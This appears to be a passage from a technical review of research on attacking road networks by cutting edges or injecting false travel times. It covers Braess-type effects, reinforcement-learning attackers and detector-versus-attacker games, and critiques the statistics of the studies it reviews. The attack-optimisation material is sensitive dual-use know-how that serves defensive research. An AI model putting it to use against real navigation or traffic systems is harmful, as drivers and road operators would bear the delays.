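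In practice, Miller and colleagues nearly always found the optimal attack. Their algorithm treats the attack as a covering problem. Every competing route that is no longer than the chosen one must lose at least one edge, and removing an edge eliminates all the routes that use it. There may be far too many such routes to list, so the algorithm starts with an empty list. It adds the shortest competing route, finds a low-cost set of removals that breaks every route on the list, and repeats until no competing route is as short as the chosen one. In 99% of the experiments, the number of routes it had to consider was at most 5% of the number of edges.

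Finding the lowest-cost removals for the list is the hard part. One variant of the algorithm first allows fractional removals. This produces a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. If the solution contains only whole removals, it must be optimal, because allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum cost.

Sometimes the solution contains fractions. Suppose there are three competing routes and three edges that each cost 1 to remove, and each edge lies on a different pair of the routes. Removing half of each edge satisfies the linear program at a cost of 1.5, but a real attacker has to remove two whole edges. In such cases the algorithm rounds the fractions at random until it finds a set of removals that works.

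This variant found the optimum in over 98% of more than 20,000 trials. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* reports a lower figure, over 86%, on a somewhat different collection of networks. Both results are far better than theory guarantees. If the list contains 100 routes, a simpler variant of the algorithm is guaranteed only to find an attack whose cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, times the optimum.

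Most of these trials used other kinds of networks, including random graphs, a power grid and links between Wikipedia pages, but some used the roads of Pennsylvania and the north-eastern United States. On the road networks and on regular grids, an even simpler rule came close to the optimum. It repeatedly finds the shortest competing route and removes the edge with the lowest removal cost, without looking ahead. The full algorithm achieved only a slightly lower total removal cost and took about ten times as long. The problem's NP-completeness therefore gave these road networks almost no protection against this kind of attack.

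Forcing traffic through a chosen node, without specifying a route, was somewhat harder. In *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, grids and road networks were the only networks where quick methods mostly failed to match a search allowed up to 24 hours. This happened largely when all edges had the same length. With real road lengths, the quick methods usually did as well as the long search.

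The type of budget also affects how hard the problem is. If the attacker can slow edges by any amount and each added minute counts against the budget, a linear program can find the way to force a route that uses the least budget, with no need to round fractions. The 2024 attacker of Eghtesad and colleagues has this kind of budget, a limit on the total number of false minutes. So if travel times were fixed, forcing a route with such a budget would be easy.

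Defenders can also use the linear program, because its optimal value is a lower bound on the budget an attacker needs.

### A false delay on one of two roads

With fixed travel times, removing an edge can never help the traveller, because every remaining route was available before. When thousands of drivers share the roads, removing an edge can help them, as the earlier example of the wide and narrow roads showed. On other roads, the same kind of attack can help or harm drivers depending on its size.

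Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a main road that takes 10 + x/100 minutes and a side road that takes 15 + x/100 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on that road. At equilibrium, 750 drivers use the main road and 250 use the side road. Both roads take 17.5 minutes, so total travel time is 17,500 minutes.

Now an attacker adds d false minutes to the main road. If x is the number of drivers on the main road, they switch to the side road until the two observed times are equal:

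10 + d + x/100 = 15 + (1,000 − x)/100, which gives x = 750 − 50d

The real total is then

17,187.5 + 50 × (d − 2.5)²

A false delay on the side road has the same effect as a negative d. The formula holds from d = −5, when everyone uses the main road, to d = 15, when everyone uses the side road.

| False delay | Drivers on main road | Real time, main road | Real time, side road | Total travel time |
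|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 17.5 min | 17.5 min | 17,500 min |
| 2.5 min on main road | 625 | 16.25 min | 18.75 min | 17,187.5 min |
| 5 min on main road | 500 | 15 min | 20 min | 17,500 min |
| 10 min on main road | 250 | 12.5 min | 22.5 min | 20,000 min |
| 15 min on main road | 0 | 10 min | 25 min | 25,000 min |
| 5 min on side road | 1,000 | 20 min | 15 min | 20,000 min |
| 7.5 min on main road, 2.5 min on side road | 500 | 15 min | 20 min | 17,500 min |

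A small false delay on the main road reduces total travel time because a driver there slows the others more than a driver on the side road does. At equilibrium, one more driver adds 7.5 minutes to the others' combined travel time on the main road, but only 2.5 minutes on the side road. Moving a driver to the side road therefore saves the others about 5 minutes, while the driver's own time hardly changes. The saving from each additional driver shrinks as more drivers move, and reaches zero at a false delay of 2.5 minutes, which has the same effect as a well-chosen toll. Any further delay increases the total, and beyond 5 minutes the attack does net harm.

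An attacker with 10 false minutes might split them in proportion to traffic, adding 7.5 minutes to the main road and 2.5 to the side road. Only the 5-minute difference affects drivers' choices. A quarter of all drivers change roads, but the total stays at 17,500. Putting all 10 minutes on either road would raise the total to 20,000.

An attacker who adds the minutes one at a time, each where it does the most damage, can also fail. The first false minute would lower the total on the main road but raise it to 17,800 on the side road, so the attacker begins with the side road. After five minutes, everyone is on the main road and the total is 20,000. Further minutes on the side road change nothing, and a minute on the main road would lower the total. The attacker is stuck at 20,000, although putting 15 minutes on the main road would have raised the total to 25,000.

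The step-by-step rule for attacking shortest paths came with a guarantee because a new target never undoes the effect of earlier ones, but with congestion it can. A learned attacker may also get stuck if it improves its policy only in small steps.

### Braess's paradox and the resilience paradox

In the two-road example, with a false delay of 2.5 minutes, the 625 drivers on the main road each save 1.25 minutes, while the 375 on the side road each lose 1.25 minutes. On other networks, an attack can reduce every driver's travel time.

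This is possible because of Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In the earlier example with six cars, each of the two routes had one road that takes 10n minutes with n cars on it and another that takes 50 + n, and everyone needed 83 minutes. Suppose the 10n road comes first on one route and last on the other, and a new link that takes 10 + n minutes lets drivers use both. At the new equilibrium, two cars take each of the three routes, and nobody can save time by switching. Each 10n road now carries four cars and takes 40 minutes, so the old routes take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Everyone is 9 minutes slower than before the link opened, so closing it would help all six drivers.

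Yang, Lei and Zhu (2023), in *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, use a network of this shape to show that an attack can have the same effect as a closure. Thirty users of a navigation service want to get from A to B, either through C or through D, and a link from C to D lets them combine the two routes. The following travel costs reproduce all the totals in the paper:

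- A–C and D–B each cost x/10, where x is the number of users on the road.
- C–B and A–D each cost 2.
- C–D costs almost nothing.

Without an attack, the service sends ten users along each of the three routes. A–C and D–B carry 20 users each, and each route has a travel cost of 4, for a total of 120 across all users. An attacker who wants more genuine users on D–B invents trips that make C–D seem congested. The service stops recommending C–D and sends 15 users through C and 15 through D. The travel cost of each remaining route is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the total falls to 105. Falsifying the travel cost of C–D directly has the same effect.

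In another version, 20 of the 30 people ignore the service and take the link, for a total of 145. A fake accident on C–D makes these 20 split evenly between the outer routes. The service then sends its 10 users over the link, and the total drops to 120.

The attack does not make the network more resilient, although Yang and colleagues call this result a "resilience paradox". With these travel times, 105 is the lowest possible total for 30 users, and a road authority could achieve it by closing the link. The attack achieves it only because it happens to hide that link, which causes the extra delay. A false delay of 1 on both C–B and A–D would instead send all 30 users over the link. Each trip would then take 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, raising the total from 120 to 180.

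Yang and colleagues describe their example as carefully crafted, so it does not show how often such effects occur. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied which network layouts allow a closely related effect, in which drivers become slower because they learn about additional roads. Drivers in their model know different sets of roads.

They prove that, for trips between one origin and one destination, some layouts rule this out whatever the travel-time functions are. Such a layout must consist of one or more sections joined end to end, and within each section every route must include at least one road that no other route uses. The two-road network meets this condition, but the Braess network does not, because roads in their model run both ways and routes can cross the link in either direction.

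Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few real networks meet the condition. In any network that does not meet it, some choice of travel-time functions produces the paradox, although the actual functions in a given city may not. Hiding a road with a false report is the reverse of telling drivers about it, so knowing only the map is usually not enough to rule out that the report would help the drivers it deceives.

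Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. An attack on such a network can therefore reduce total travel time by at most a quarter, and the false delay in the earlier example of the wide and narrow roads reduced it by exactly that much. Attacks can increase total travel time without any such limit, because false delays can divert drivers to a road that is arbitrarily slower than their usual route.

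## Simulated attackers that learn which edges to perturb

Two experiments established reinforcement learning as a way to search for damaging attacks on road edges. In 2022, Pung trained an agent to close a few edges in a model of Davis, California. In 2024, Eghtesad and colleagues trained a team of agents to distribute false travel times across the edges of the Sioux Falls network. Both attackers did more damage than the simple rules they were compared with, but those rules were weak baselines. Neither experiment shows how well a trained attacker would do on a network it was not trained on.

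### Closing edges one at a time

Planners often look for critical roads by simulating the closure of each edge in turn and ranking the edges by the delay this causes. This is reasonable for accidents, which usually affect one place at a time, but it can miss a deliberate attack that closes several edges together. If two bridges connect a town to its suburbs, closing either one causes little delay because traffic uses the other, so neither ranks high, even though closing both would cut the suburbs off from the town. In the simulations of *Quantum Optimisation for Transport Vulnerability Identification* (2026), total travel time rose more and more steeply as more links were closed, because the closures interacted.

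Pung's attacker can choose from about 7.8 × 10^11 sets of five edges, too many to solve the problem by testing every set. If the attacker closed all five edges at once, each set would be a separate action. A learner that treats these actions as unrelated learns nothing about one set from another that shares four of its edges, so it must try every set at least once.

Pung's agent instead closes one edge every 200 simulated seconds, so its policy only has to compare 625 options at each step. The number of possible attacks is no smaller, and if the order of the closures counts, it is 120 times as large, about 9.4 × 10^13. Closing edges one at a time helps because the neural network can reuse what it learns. When closing a certain edge causes a jam in one run, training makes that choice more likely in similar traffic, even if the agent has never tried that combination of earlier closures. The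 policies settled after about 250,000 closures, or 50,000 runs of five closures each, so by then the agent had tried at most one in every 16 million combinations of five edges.

About 3,000 vehicles enter the network in each training run. At each of five measurements, the agent earns a reward based on how many more vehicles are on the road than in undisturbed traffic. The first four rewards are a third of that number, and the last is the full number. For example, if there are 30, 60, 90 and 150 extra vehicles at the first four measurements and 600 at the last, the rewards are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 600. The last measurement comes 28 minutes after the fifth closure. By then no new vehicles have entered for 25 minutes and most of those that avoided the jams have arrived, so most of the vehicles counted are stuck. The smaller rewards give the agent some early feedback on each closure.

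Pung trained eight agents, one for each combination of closure count (two to five) and traffic period (morning or evening). In the tests, the median travel time hardly changed, but many more vehicles had very long delays, which raised the average. With five closures, the agents usually closed bottlenecks first and then high-capacity roads, which pushed traffic onto small roads that soon filled up.

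Pung then compared the five-closure agents with two heuristic baselines. One closes the edge with the highest betweenness, recalculates betweenness without that edge, and repeats. The other closes whichever edge the most vehicles have entered since the previous closure. The agents raised travel times far more than either baseline, although Pung shows the comparison only in box plots, without percentages.

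Neither rule is hard to beat. Betweenness treats trips between all pairs of nodes as equally likely, but half of the trips in Pung's morning traffic end at five nodes. Traffic counts reflect where people drive, but the busiest edges may be consecutive segments of the same road, and closing a second one adds little disruption. In *Quantum percolation based dynamic propagation connectivity for critical-area identification in transport networks*, Xu, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared measures of importance on six road networks in Florida after Hurricane Irma, and their own measure picked out different areas from betweenness. Such disagreements are a reason to test a learned attacker against more than one or two measures, though they don't show which measure is right.

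The San Francisco simulations of Meng and colleagues show how much the rule for ranking edges can matter. When the attack made the top ten edges look free of traffic, total travel time rose by 0.2% with the worst of the seven rankings and by 5.3% with the best, which combines betweenness with traffic volume. Traffic volume alone did almost as well, and betweenness alone reached 3.4%. This attack draws drivers to the chosen edges, whereas closures keep them away, so the order of the rankings may not apply to closures. But a learned attacker that increases travel time by 50% more than the betweenness ranking does might still do no better than a ranking that any planner with traffic data could produce.

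Pung could also have checked the two-closure agents against the true optimum. Simulating each of the 390,000 ordered pairs of edges once would have taken about three times as many runs as training did. Traffic varies from run to run, so the worst few hundred pairs would have needed repeats, but the total would still have been manageable. For more than two closures, Pung describes earlier optimisation methods that find the worst combination exactly, but only on very small networks.

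Pung's traffic is more realistic than that of most attack studies in one respect, because a full edge admits no more vehicles and queues spread back to the edges behind it. But the travel-time formula, as printed, is flawed because it makes the driving time on an edge jump from 2.4 to 3.9 times the free-flow time when the edge becomes 80% full. If the program uses the same formula, an agent could learn to push edges just past that point, and some of the resulting damage would not occur on a real road.

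### Dividing a budget of false minutes

Pung's agent picks one item from a list, whereas the 2024 attacker has to set 76 false delays at every time step, each of which can be any number of seconds within the budget. For such actions, Eghtesad and colleagues start from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In DDPG, the policy network is called the actor, and the network that estimates an action's value is called the critic.

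If the critic's estimate rises when one edge gets an extra second of false delay and falls when another does, training shifts the actor's output towards the first edge. This process is limited by how well the critic can distinguish between edges. According to Eghtesad and colleagues, the actor's training signal weakens as the number of outputs grows.

The behaviour of the simulated drivers probably makes this worse. They all take the shortest path, so a few seconds of false delay on an edge usually have no effect. But when one more second makes another path shorter, every vehicle making the same trip switches to it at once. During training, random noise changes all 76 delays together so that the agent tries new actions, and the critic has to learn which of them caused the switch.

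Eghtesad and colleagues therefore split Sioux Falls into four districts with k-means clustering, a method that here groups intersections by their free-flow travel time from a central one. Each edge belongs to the district in which it starts, so a district has 19 edges on average. Four agents that shared one budget would compete for it, however, and the effect of one agent's choice would depend on how much the others took. A fifth agent, the high-level agent, prevents this by dividing the budget first. Each time step has three stages:

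1. The high-level actor receives two numbers per district, the vehicles on its edges and the vehicles about to choose an edge there. It sets each district's share of the budget.
2. Each district actor receives that share and the details of its own edges, and divides the share among them.
3. The simulator adds the false minutes to the observed travel times and moves the vehicles. It then returns a reward to each agent.

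With a budget of 30 minutes, the high-level agent might give half to one district, whose agent might put 60% of its 15 minutes on a single edge, so that drivers see a false delay of nine minutes there. Dividing the work this way gives each agent a much smaller problem. However, the high-level agent never sees individual edges and the district agents never see each other's streets, so the team could easily miss an attack that depends on two particular edges in different districts. Training took 200,000 steps and ran on a laptop.

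The main heuristic baseline, which Eghtesad and colleagues call greedy, spreads the budget in proportion to traffic:

false delay on edge e = B × sₑ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇₆)

Here B is the budget and sₑ is the number of vehicles that are now at an intersection and whose shortest path includes edge e. These paths use the real travel times, without the attacker's additions. With a budget of 30 minutes, an edge that accounts for a tenth of the sum gets three minutes.

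An ablation study replaced parts of the design and measured the difference to find out which ones help. It compared the following attackers.

| Attacker | Division among districts | Division among edges |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No districts | Greedy rule for all 76 edges |
| Single agent (DDPG) | No districts | One trained agent for all 76 edges |
| Greedy with districts | In proportion to vehicles choosing an edge | Greedy rule in each district |
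| Trained district agents only | In proportion to vehicles choosing an edge | Four trained agents |
| Trained high-level agent only | Trained agent | Greedy rule in each district |
| Full hierarchy | Trained agent | Four trained agents |

The ablation tests whether training helps at each level, but not whether the attacker benefits from reacting to traffic. Testing that would require comparing the attacker with the best set of 76 false delays that stays the same throughout a run. If the fixed set did nearly as much damage, reinforcement learning would be using a lot of computation to achieve little more than a fixed list could. Eghtesad and colleagues also leave open how the number of districts affects the result. They note that the starting points of the clustering can affect training and need further study.

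### Two results that both include 50%

The paper reports that the full hierarchy performed 10 to 50% better than the alternatives, depending on the budget. It also reports that the attacker increased the total travel time of all drivers by 50% compared with normal traffic.

The 10 to 50% improvement is measured against alternative attacks, while the 50% increase is measured against normal traffic. Suppose total travel time is 100 without an attack and 95 under the greedy attack. An attack that results in 50% more travel time than the greedy one brings the total to 142.5, which is 42.5% above normal. The paper does not specify which alternatives the 10 to 50% refers to, or which budget produced the 50% increase over normal traffic.

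Only the greedy attacks reduced total travel time in these simulations. They put the longest false delays on the edges that most vehicles want to use. These edges are often the most congested, so the attacks tend to reduce traffic where each extra vehicle adds the most to total travel time. In the earlier two-road example, a similar split of the budget left total travel time unchanged.

Meng and colleagues observed the same effect in their model of San Francisco, but the largest reduction from any of their false travel times was only 0.05%.

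So beating the greedy rule shows mainly that the trained attacker has learned to avoid helping drivers. A harder test would compare the attacker with a simple search that starts from some set of false delays, changes a few at random and keeps each change that raises total travel time. With the same 200,000 simulation steps, the search could run 4,000 trials of 50 steps each. Computing the exact optimum is probably infeasible even on Sioux Falls, because the attacker chooses 76 continuous values at every step and each choice changes the traffic that follows.

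The comparison also includes very little repetition. Eghtesad and colleagues set all random seeds to zero so that others could reproduce their results. The seeds determine the networks' starting weights and the noise in training, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different seeds. A difference between two rows of the ablation may therefore come from the design or from luck. They also searched for the best training settings and reported only those. If they used the same seed for this search, the settings may suit that seed, whereas the greedy rule has nothing to tune. Pung's results have a similar weakness, because testing each agent in 20 runs shows how much traffic varies but not how much a second agent with the same training would differ.

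The paper's table also contradicts its text on the learning rates and discount factors, so the headings for the district agents and the high-level agent may be swapped. Others should be able to check this in the public source code.

The 50% increase could be too low even for this simulator. The settings list 400 steps for a training run but only 50 for an evaluation, so a vehicle still stuck when an evaluation ends adds at most 50 steps to the total, however long it would have taken to arrive. The total therefore understates the worst jams.

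As an estimate for real attacks, the figure is more likely too high than too low. Every simulated driver follows the observed travel times, the attacker sees every vehicle, and nobody checks for false data. The attacker can also falsify the data for all 76 edges at once. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) criticises similar assumptions in research on attacks against traffic forecasts, and calls it implausible for an attacker to rewrite the data of even 20% of a city. It proposes that studies specify separately which places an attacker can observe, which it can change and where the damage counts. The 2024 attacker can observe and change the whole network, and damage counts everywhere in it. Pung's attacker also observes the whole network but can change at most five edges, which is a more believable reach.

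### Later attackers

Few researchers have since trained attackers that act on road edges. The main example is the 2026 attacker of Eghtesad and colleagues, which learns against a detector. It was tested on Sioux Falls and two artificial networks with 16 and 55 edges, which are no larger than the networks used before. The statistics are better, because the seeds are no longer fixed and each comparison uses 64 runs of each attacker or detector. The runs use policies that are already trained, so they account for chance variation in the traffic but not in the training. However, Eghtesad and colleagues report that their method is not very sensitive to its random starting point.

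Other learned attackers influence traffic by different means. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city where a third of the drivers become self-driving vehicles that learn which route to take each day. Under one of the six reward settings, these vehicles are malicious and cause congestion through their choice of routes, without needing false data. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes an attacker that learns to mislead adaptive traffic signals by inventing a connected vehicle and other vehicles that it claims to detect.

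### From 76 edges to a real city

Eghtesad and colleagues designed their hierarchy for networks such as those of Anaheim and Chicago, but tested it only on Sioux Falls. In principle, it could keep the number of values each agent sets small even on larger networks. The simplified Chicago network has 2,950 edges, which could be divided into 54 districts of about 55 edges each. No agent would then have to set more than 55 numbers, fewer than the 76 that a single agent must set on Sioux Falls. The detailed Chicago network has 39,018 edges, slightly fewer than 34 × 34 × 34, so adding a third level could limit each agent to 34 numbers.

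The difficulty would shift to coordination. With 54 districts, 55 agents would learn at once, and each would face traffic that changes as the others change their policies. Vehicles would also cross many more district boundaries, but a district agent is rewarded only for delays in its own district. Sparse traffic is another problem, because many false delays then affect no vehicles, and the agents would get less feedback from each attempt. In the Sioux Falls data, 100 to 500 vehicles travel between each pair of nodes, whereas in a dataset for Eastern Massachusetts, more than 75% of the pairs have no vehicles.

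The 2024 policies are also tied to the network they were trained on. They read the figures for each edge from a list of fixed length and order, so a policy trained on Sioux Falls cannot run on Anaheim. In both founding experiments, the attackers were tested on the same roads they had trained on, with nearly the same trip patterns. Eghtesad and colleagues varied the number of vehicles by only 5%, and Pung trained separate agents for the morning and the evening. It is therefore unclear whether the agents learned anything general about vulnerable roads or only which edges to perturb in one network.

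Graph neural networks, which Eghtesad and colleagues suggest for future work, can remove this restriction. A graph neural network describes each part of a network by combining information from its neighbours. It uses the same calculation everywhere, so it works on networks of any size. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Vulnerable Nodes in Urban Infrastructure Interdependent Network*, used one to train an agent that removes intersections and power stations. Their larger road network has 4,825 nodes. When they tested the agent on newly generated networks, they recalculated the node descriptions but kept the part of the agent that chooses among nodes, and the agent still did more damage than two simple rules.

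But Mao and colleagues measure damage to roads by counting the pairs of intersections that can still reach each other. If ten intersections split into groups of six and four, the count falls from 45 to 21. This count is much easier to calculate than simulated traffic, which is probably why the method can handle thousands of nodes. Their road networks are also easy to break up. The larger one has only 5,025 edges, barely more than its number of nodes, so there are few ways round a missing intersection. An attacker that uses false data cannot cut any connection, so we can infer little from these results about the delay it could cause.

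Learned defenders have been tested further on unseen networks than learned attackers have. Irsoy (2026), in *TANGCO*, trained a policy that divides a fixed amount of capacity among a network's nodes to stop overloads from spreading. After training on artificial networks, it did as well on unseen real ones as policies trained for each of them, and training time grew almost in proportion to network size. The model covers power grids and computer clusters as well as traffic. An overloaded node in it passes its load to its neighbours, so it does not represent drivers choosing routes across a whole city. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, which is closer to road traffic, describes a learned signal controller for disrupted networks, first tested on Sioux Falls and then validated on the larger Anaheim network. Neither study proves that a learned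 attacker would transfer equally well, but they suggest that network size alone is not a fundamental obstacle.

The best available simulations of the damage that false travel times could do in a real city use fixed rules. Waniek and colleagues applied such a rule to Chicago, and Meng and colleagues applied one to the 8,418 ordinary road segments of their San Francisco model. In San Francisco, the most damaging attack on ten segments raised total travel time from 40,041 to 42,164 vehicle-hours, an average of 43 seconds per vehicle. Attacking a single segment raised total travel time by at most 1.3%.

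Meng and colleagues estimate that the worst attack would cost $79 million a year, or about $317,000 per working day, if it succeeded on all 250 working days and nobody corrected the data. The 5.3% increase is far below the 50% on Sioux Falls, but the attacks are too different to compare directly. Meng's sets constant false times on ten segments in a large city, while the Sioux Falls attacker can change every edge of a tiny network at every step. A learned attacker limited to the same ten segments could probably do more damage than a fixed rule by reacting to traffic, but no one appears to have trained one on a network of that size.

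## Simulated contests between attackers and detectors

In the 2024 simulation by Eghtesad and colleagues, nobody checks whether the travel times that drivers see are true. An obvious remedy is a detector, a program that monitors the reported times and raises an alarm when they look false. An operator could collect examples of past attacks and train the detector to tell them from normal traffic.

Such a detector works only while attackers behave as they did before. Suppose every recorded attack added at least ten false minutes to some edge. The detector may learn to raise an alarm at five minutes, which classifies every recorded example correctly. An attacker who discovers this can add four minutes to each of several edges instead. The operator can retrain the detector on the new attack, but the attacker can change methods again, and the operator never learns how much damage the next attack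 could do.

*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* recommends anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like, without any examples of attacks, and flag anything unlikely. But an attacker who knows the detector's threshold can search for the most harmful false data that stays below it.

Game theory offers a way out of this race. The operator assumes that the attacker will respond to the detector as well as possible, and picks the detector with that response in mind:

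choose the detector so as to minimise (the greatest total travel time that any attacker can cause against it)

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose an attacker can falsify the data for a north road or a south road, and the operator has the staff to check only one at a time. A check prevents all the damage, while an unchecked attack adds the following vehicle-hours.

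| | Operator checks north | Operator checks south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker falsifies north | 0 | 600 |
| Attacker falsifies south | 300 | 0 |

If the operator always checks the north road, the attacker attacks the south road and adds 300 vehicle-hours; if the operator always checks the south road, the attacker attacks the north road and adds 600. The operator does better by choosing at random, checking the north road with probability q. An attack on the north road then adds 600 × (1 − q) on average, and an attack on the south road adds 300 × q. The two are equal at q = 2/3, where each adds 200. The attacker gains nothing by learning this probability, as long as each day's choice stays secret.

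A mixed strategy is a rule of this kind, which picks among several options with fixed probabilities. The attacker's best mixed strategy is to falsify north a third of the time and south two thirds of the time, which adds 200 on average whichever road the operator checks. Together the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. (User equilibrium applies the same condition to drivers choosing routes.)

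In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy limits the operator's average loss no matter what the attacker does. An operator who checks north two thirds of the time loses at most 200 vehicle-hours on average. A detector trained on past attacks does not guarantee such a limit.

### Policy-space response oracles

The two-road game has four outcomes, so a little algebra solves it. A detector for a whole road network is a neural network, and nobody could list all possible neural networks in a table. The method of policy-space response oracles, which dates from 2017, starts with a very small table and adds only policies that turn out to be useful:

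1. Give each side one simple policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Simulate every pairing of the policies found so far, enter the average damage in a table, and solve the table for its equilibrium.
3. Train a new attacker to do as much damage as possible against the detector's current mixed strategy, and a new detector to do as well as possible against the attacker's.
4. Add both to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither new policy improves on the current equilibrium.

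The opponent doesn't learn during step 3, so the policy in training can treat it as part of the simulator and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The method runs as follows on the two roads, with the attacker going first in each round.

| Round | New attack | New defence | Damage at the table's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | Falsify north | Check north | 0 |
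| 2 | Falsify south | Check south | 200 |
| 3 | Nothing better | Nothing better | 200 |

After the first round, the operator always checks north and appears perfectly safe, as would any operator whose detector has handled every attack on record. In the second round, the attacker finds the attack that was missing from the first.

Both sides can also learn at the same time. Wang (2025), in *Simulation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Network Interdiction Games*, did this on a small network where the defender can protect up to three edges and the attacker can remove up to two. After 1,000 rounds, both sides had settled into mixed strategies. The defender used its three options 34, 13 and 53% of the time, and the attacker used its three 23, 55 and 22%.

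The two sides settled down, but this does not prove that they reached an equilibrium. The defender's expected score rose to over 4, and the attacker's to about 2, from 3.5 and 1.875 in a calculation where each side expects the other to choose evenly at random. Both sides cannot improve at once in a zero-sum game, so the scores probably reflect different assumptions about the opponent.

### Approximate best responses

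If step 3 always found the exact best response, policy-space response would end at an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the method can stop too early. Suppose training had missed the attack on the south road in the second round. The method would have stopped with an operator who always checks north and a predicted damage of zero, although the true worst case is 300.

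If training misses a good detector, the operator gets a weaker defence than necessary, but the damage predicted for that defence can still be right. The predicted damage is too low if training misses a good attack. If the trained attacks always came within 5 vehicle-hours of the best possible one, the prediction would be wrong by at most 5 vehicle-hours, but nobody knows the size of this gap in a large network.

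One way to check the predicted damage is to freeze the finished detector and train many new attackers against it, from different starting points and for longer than before. If none of them does much more damage than predicted, the prediction is more credible but still unproved.

### The detection game of 2026

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka applied policy-space response to road traffic in their 2026 study. Their attacker observes the whole simulation and can add any number of false minutes to the travel time of any edge. The detector observes only what drivers do, the travel time of every edge with any false minutes included. At each time step, it uses the values from the last five steps to decide whether to raise an alarm.

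Five steps of data help the detector because a real jam grows as vehicles arrive from neighbouring edges, whereas a false one can appear suddenly on an edge that few vehicles were approaching. This difference probably fades as an attack goes on, since diverted drivers cause real congestion elsewhere.

The assumption that a single correct alarm ends the attack is generous to the defender. A navigation service that knows its data are false still has to find out which edges are affected and what their true travel times are, and the detector's yes-or-no answer doesn't help with either. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) proposes a similar contest for electricity grids, in which the defender must also locate the false data.

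To discourage constant alarms, the training reward includes a penalty of 1 for each false one:

detector's reward at each step = −(number of vehicles still travelling) − (1 if the alarm is false)

Taken literally, the penalty for a false alarm is no larger than the penalty for one vehicle spending one extra step on the road. The Sioux Falls data contain trips between more than 500 pairs of nodes, with at least 100 vehicles each by the 2024 paper's description, so total travel time is more than 50,000 vehicle-steps. False alarms at each of a run's 50 steps would add a penalty of less than 0.1% of that total. Unless the program rescales the reward, the penalty does almost nothing to discourage false alarms.

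The published results omit the false-alarm rate, which an operator would need to know. Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A detector that makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 decisions produces about 526 false alarms a year. If one real attack occurred that year, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. False alarms do not affect traffic in the simulation, but a real service that responded to one by ignoring live data would send drivers into jams.

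The penalty for false alarms also slightly weakens the theory. Eghtesad and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to a zero-sum game, arguing that the penalty depends only on the detector's strategy. But it also depends on the attacker's strategy, because it applies only to alarms at steps without an attack, and the attacker decides which steps those are. The penalty is so small that this probably makes little difference to the results.

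Training used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each new attacker trained for 5 million steps and each new detector for 2 million. At the speed reported for Sioux Falls, one round takes about ten hours, and the ten rounds specified in the settings would take about four days on a single workstation. According to the study, the strategies converged after only a few rounds.

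### Results on three networks

The comparisons replace one side's trained policy with a simpler one. The attack baselines are the greedy rule from 2024 and a random attack that chooses one district and adds delays to all its edges. The defence baseline is an anomaly detector adapted from *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*. It fits a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many variables, to the travel times observed in normal runs. The fit uses the average of each travel time and how the times vary together. The detector raises an alarm when the last five steps are too unlikely under that distribution.

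| Network | Total travel time above normal when both sides are trained | Trained attacker's margin over best baseline | Trained detector's margin over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 16 edges | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| Artificial, 55 edges | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls, 76 edges | 38% | 22% | 14% |

The study describes the first column of percentages inconsistently. According to its results section, the detector limits deviations in total travel time "by" 35, 24 and 38%, which suggests that these are the shares of the damage it prevents. According to its conclusion, deviations are limited "to" 34%. "To" is almost certainly right, because the three figures come from a comparison with normal traffic and so can measure only the delay that remains.

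A percentage of damage prevented would not mean much in these simulations, because without a detector only their length limits the damage. The figures in the paper's conclusion also seem to be mixed up. It gives 34% for the remaining deviation and 22% for the improvement over other defences, but in the results, 34% is the detector's margin on the 55-edge network and 22% is the attacker's margin on Sioux Falls.

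If the margins refer to total travel time, they can be used to estimate the delay from the best baseline attack. On Sioux Falls, with normal total travel time set to 100, the trained attacker raises it to 138 against the trained detector. The best baseline attack against the same detector would raise it to about 138/1.22 = 113. The same calculation gives 113 for the 16-edge network and 112 for the 55-edge one. The best baseline attack would therefore add 12 or 13% in all three networks, and learning to evade the detector roughly doubles or triples the added delay.

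The trained detector's benefit varies more between networks. Against the trained attacker on Sioux Falls, the anomaly detector would allow a total of about 157 to 160, depending on how the study calculates the 14%. The trained detector therefore removes roughly a third of the added delay there, but only about an eighth on the smallest network. The anomaly detector's performance depends heavily on its threshold, which is missing from the list of settings. A better threshold might narrow the gap.

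Surprisingly, much delay remains even though one correct alarm ends an attack and false alarms carry little penalty. The way each run starts may explain this. The 2026 program extends the 2024 simulation, which releases all vehicles at step zero. If the 2026 program does the same, every driver chooses a first road while the attacker can falsify all the edges by any amount, and an alarm in that step may come too late. On a real road network, drivers set out at different times, so a short attack would mislead only some of them.

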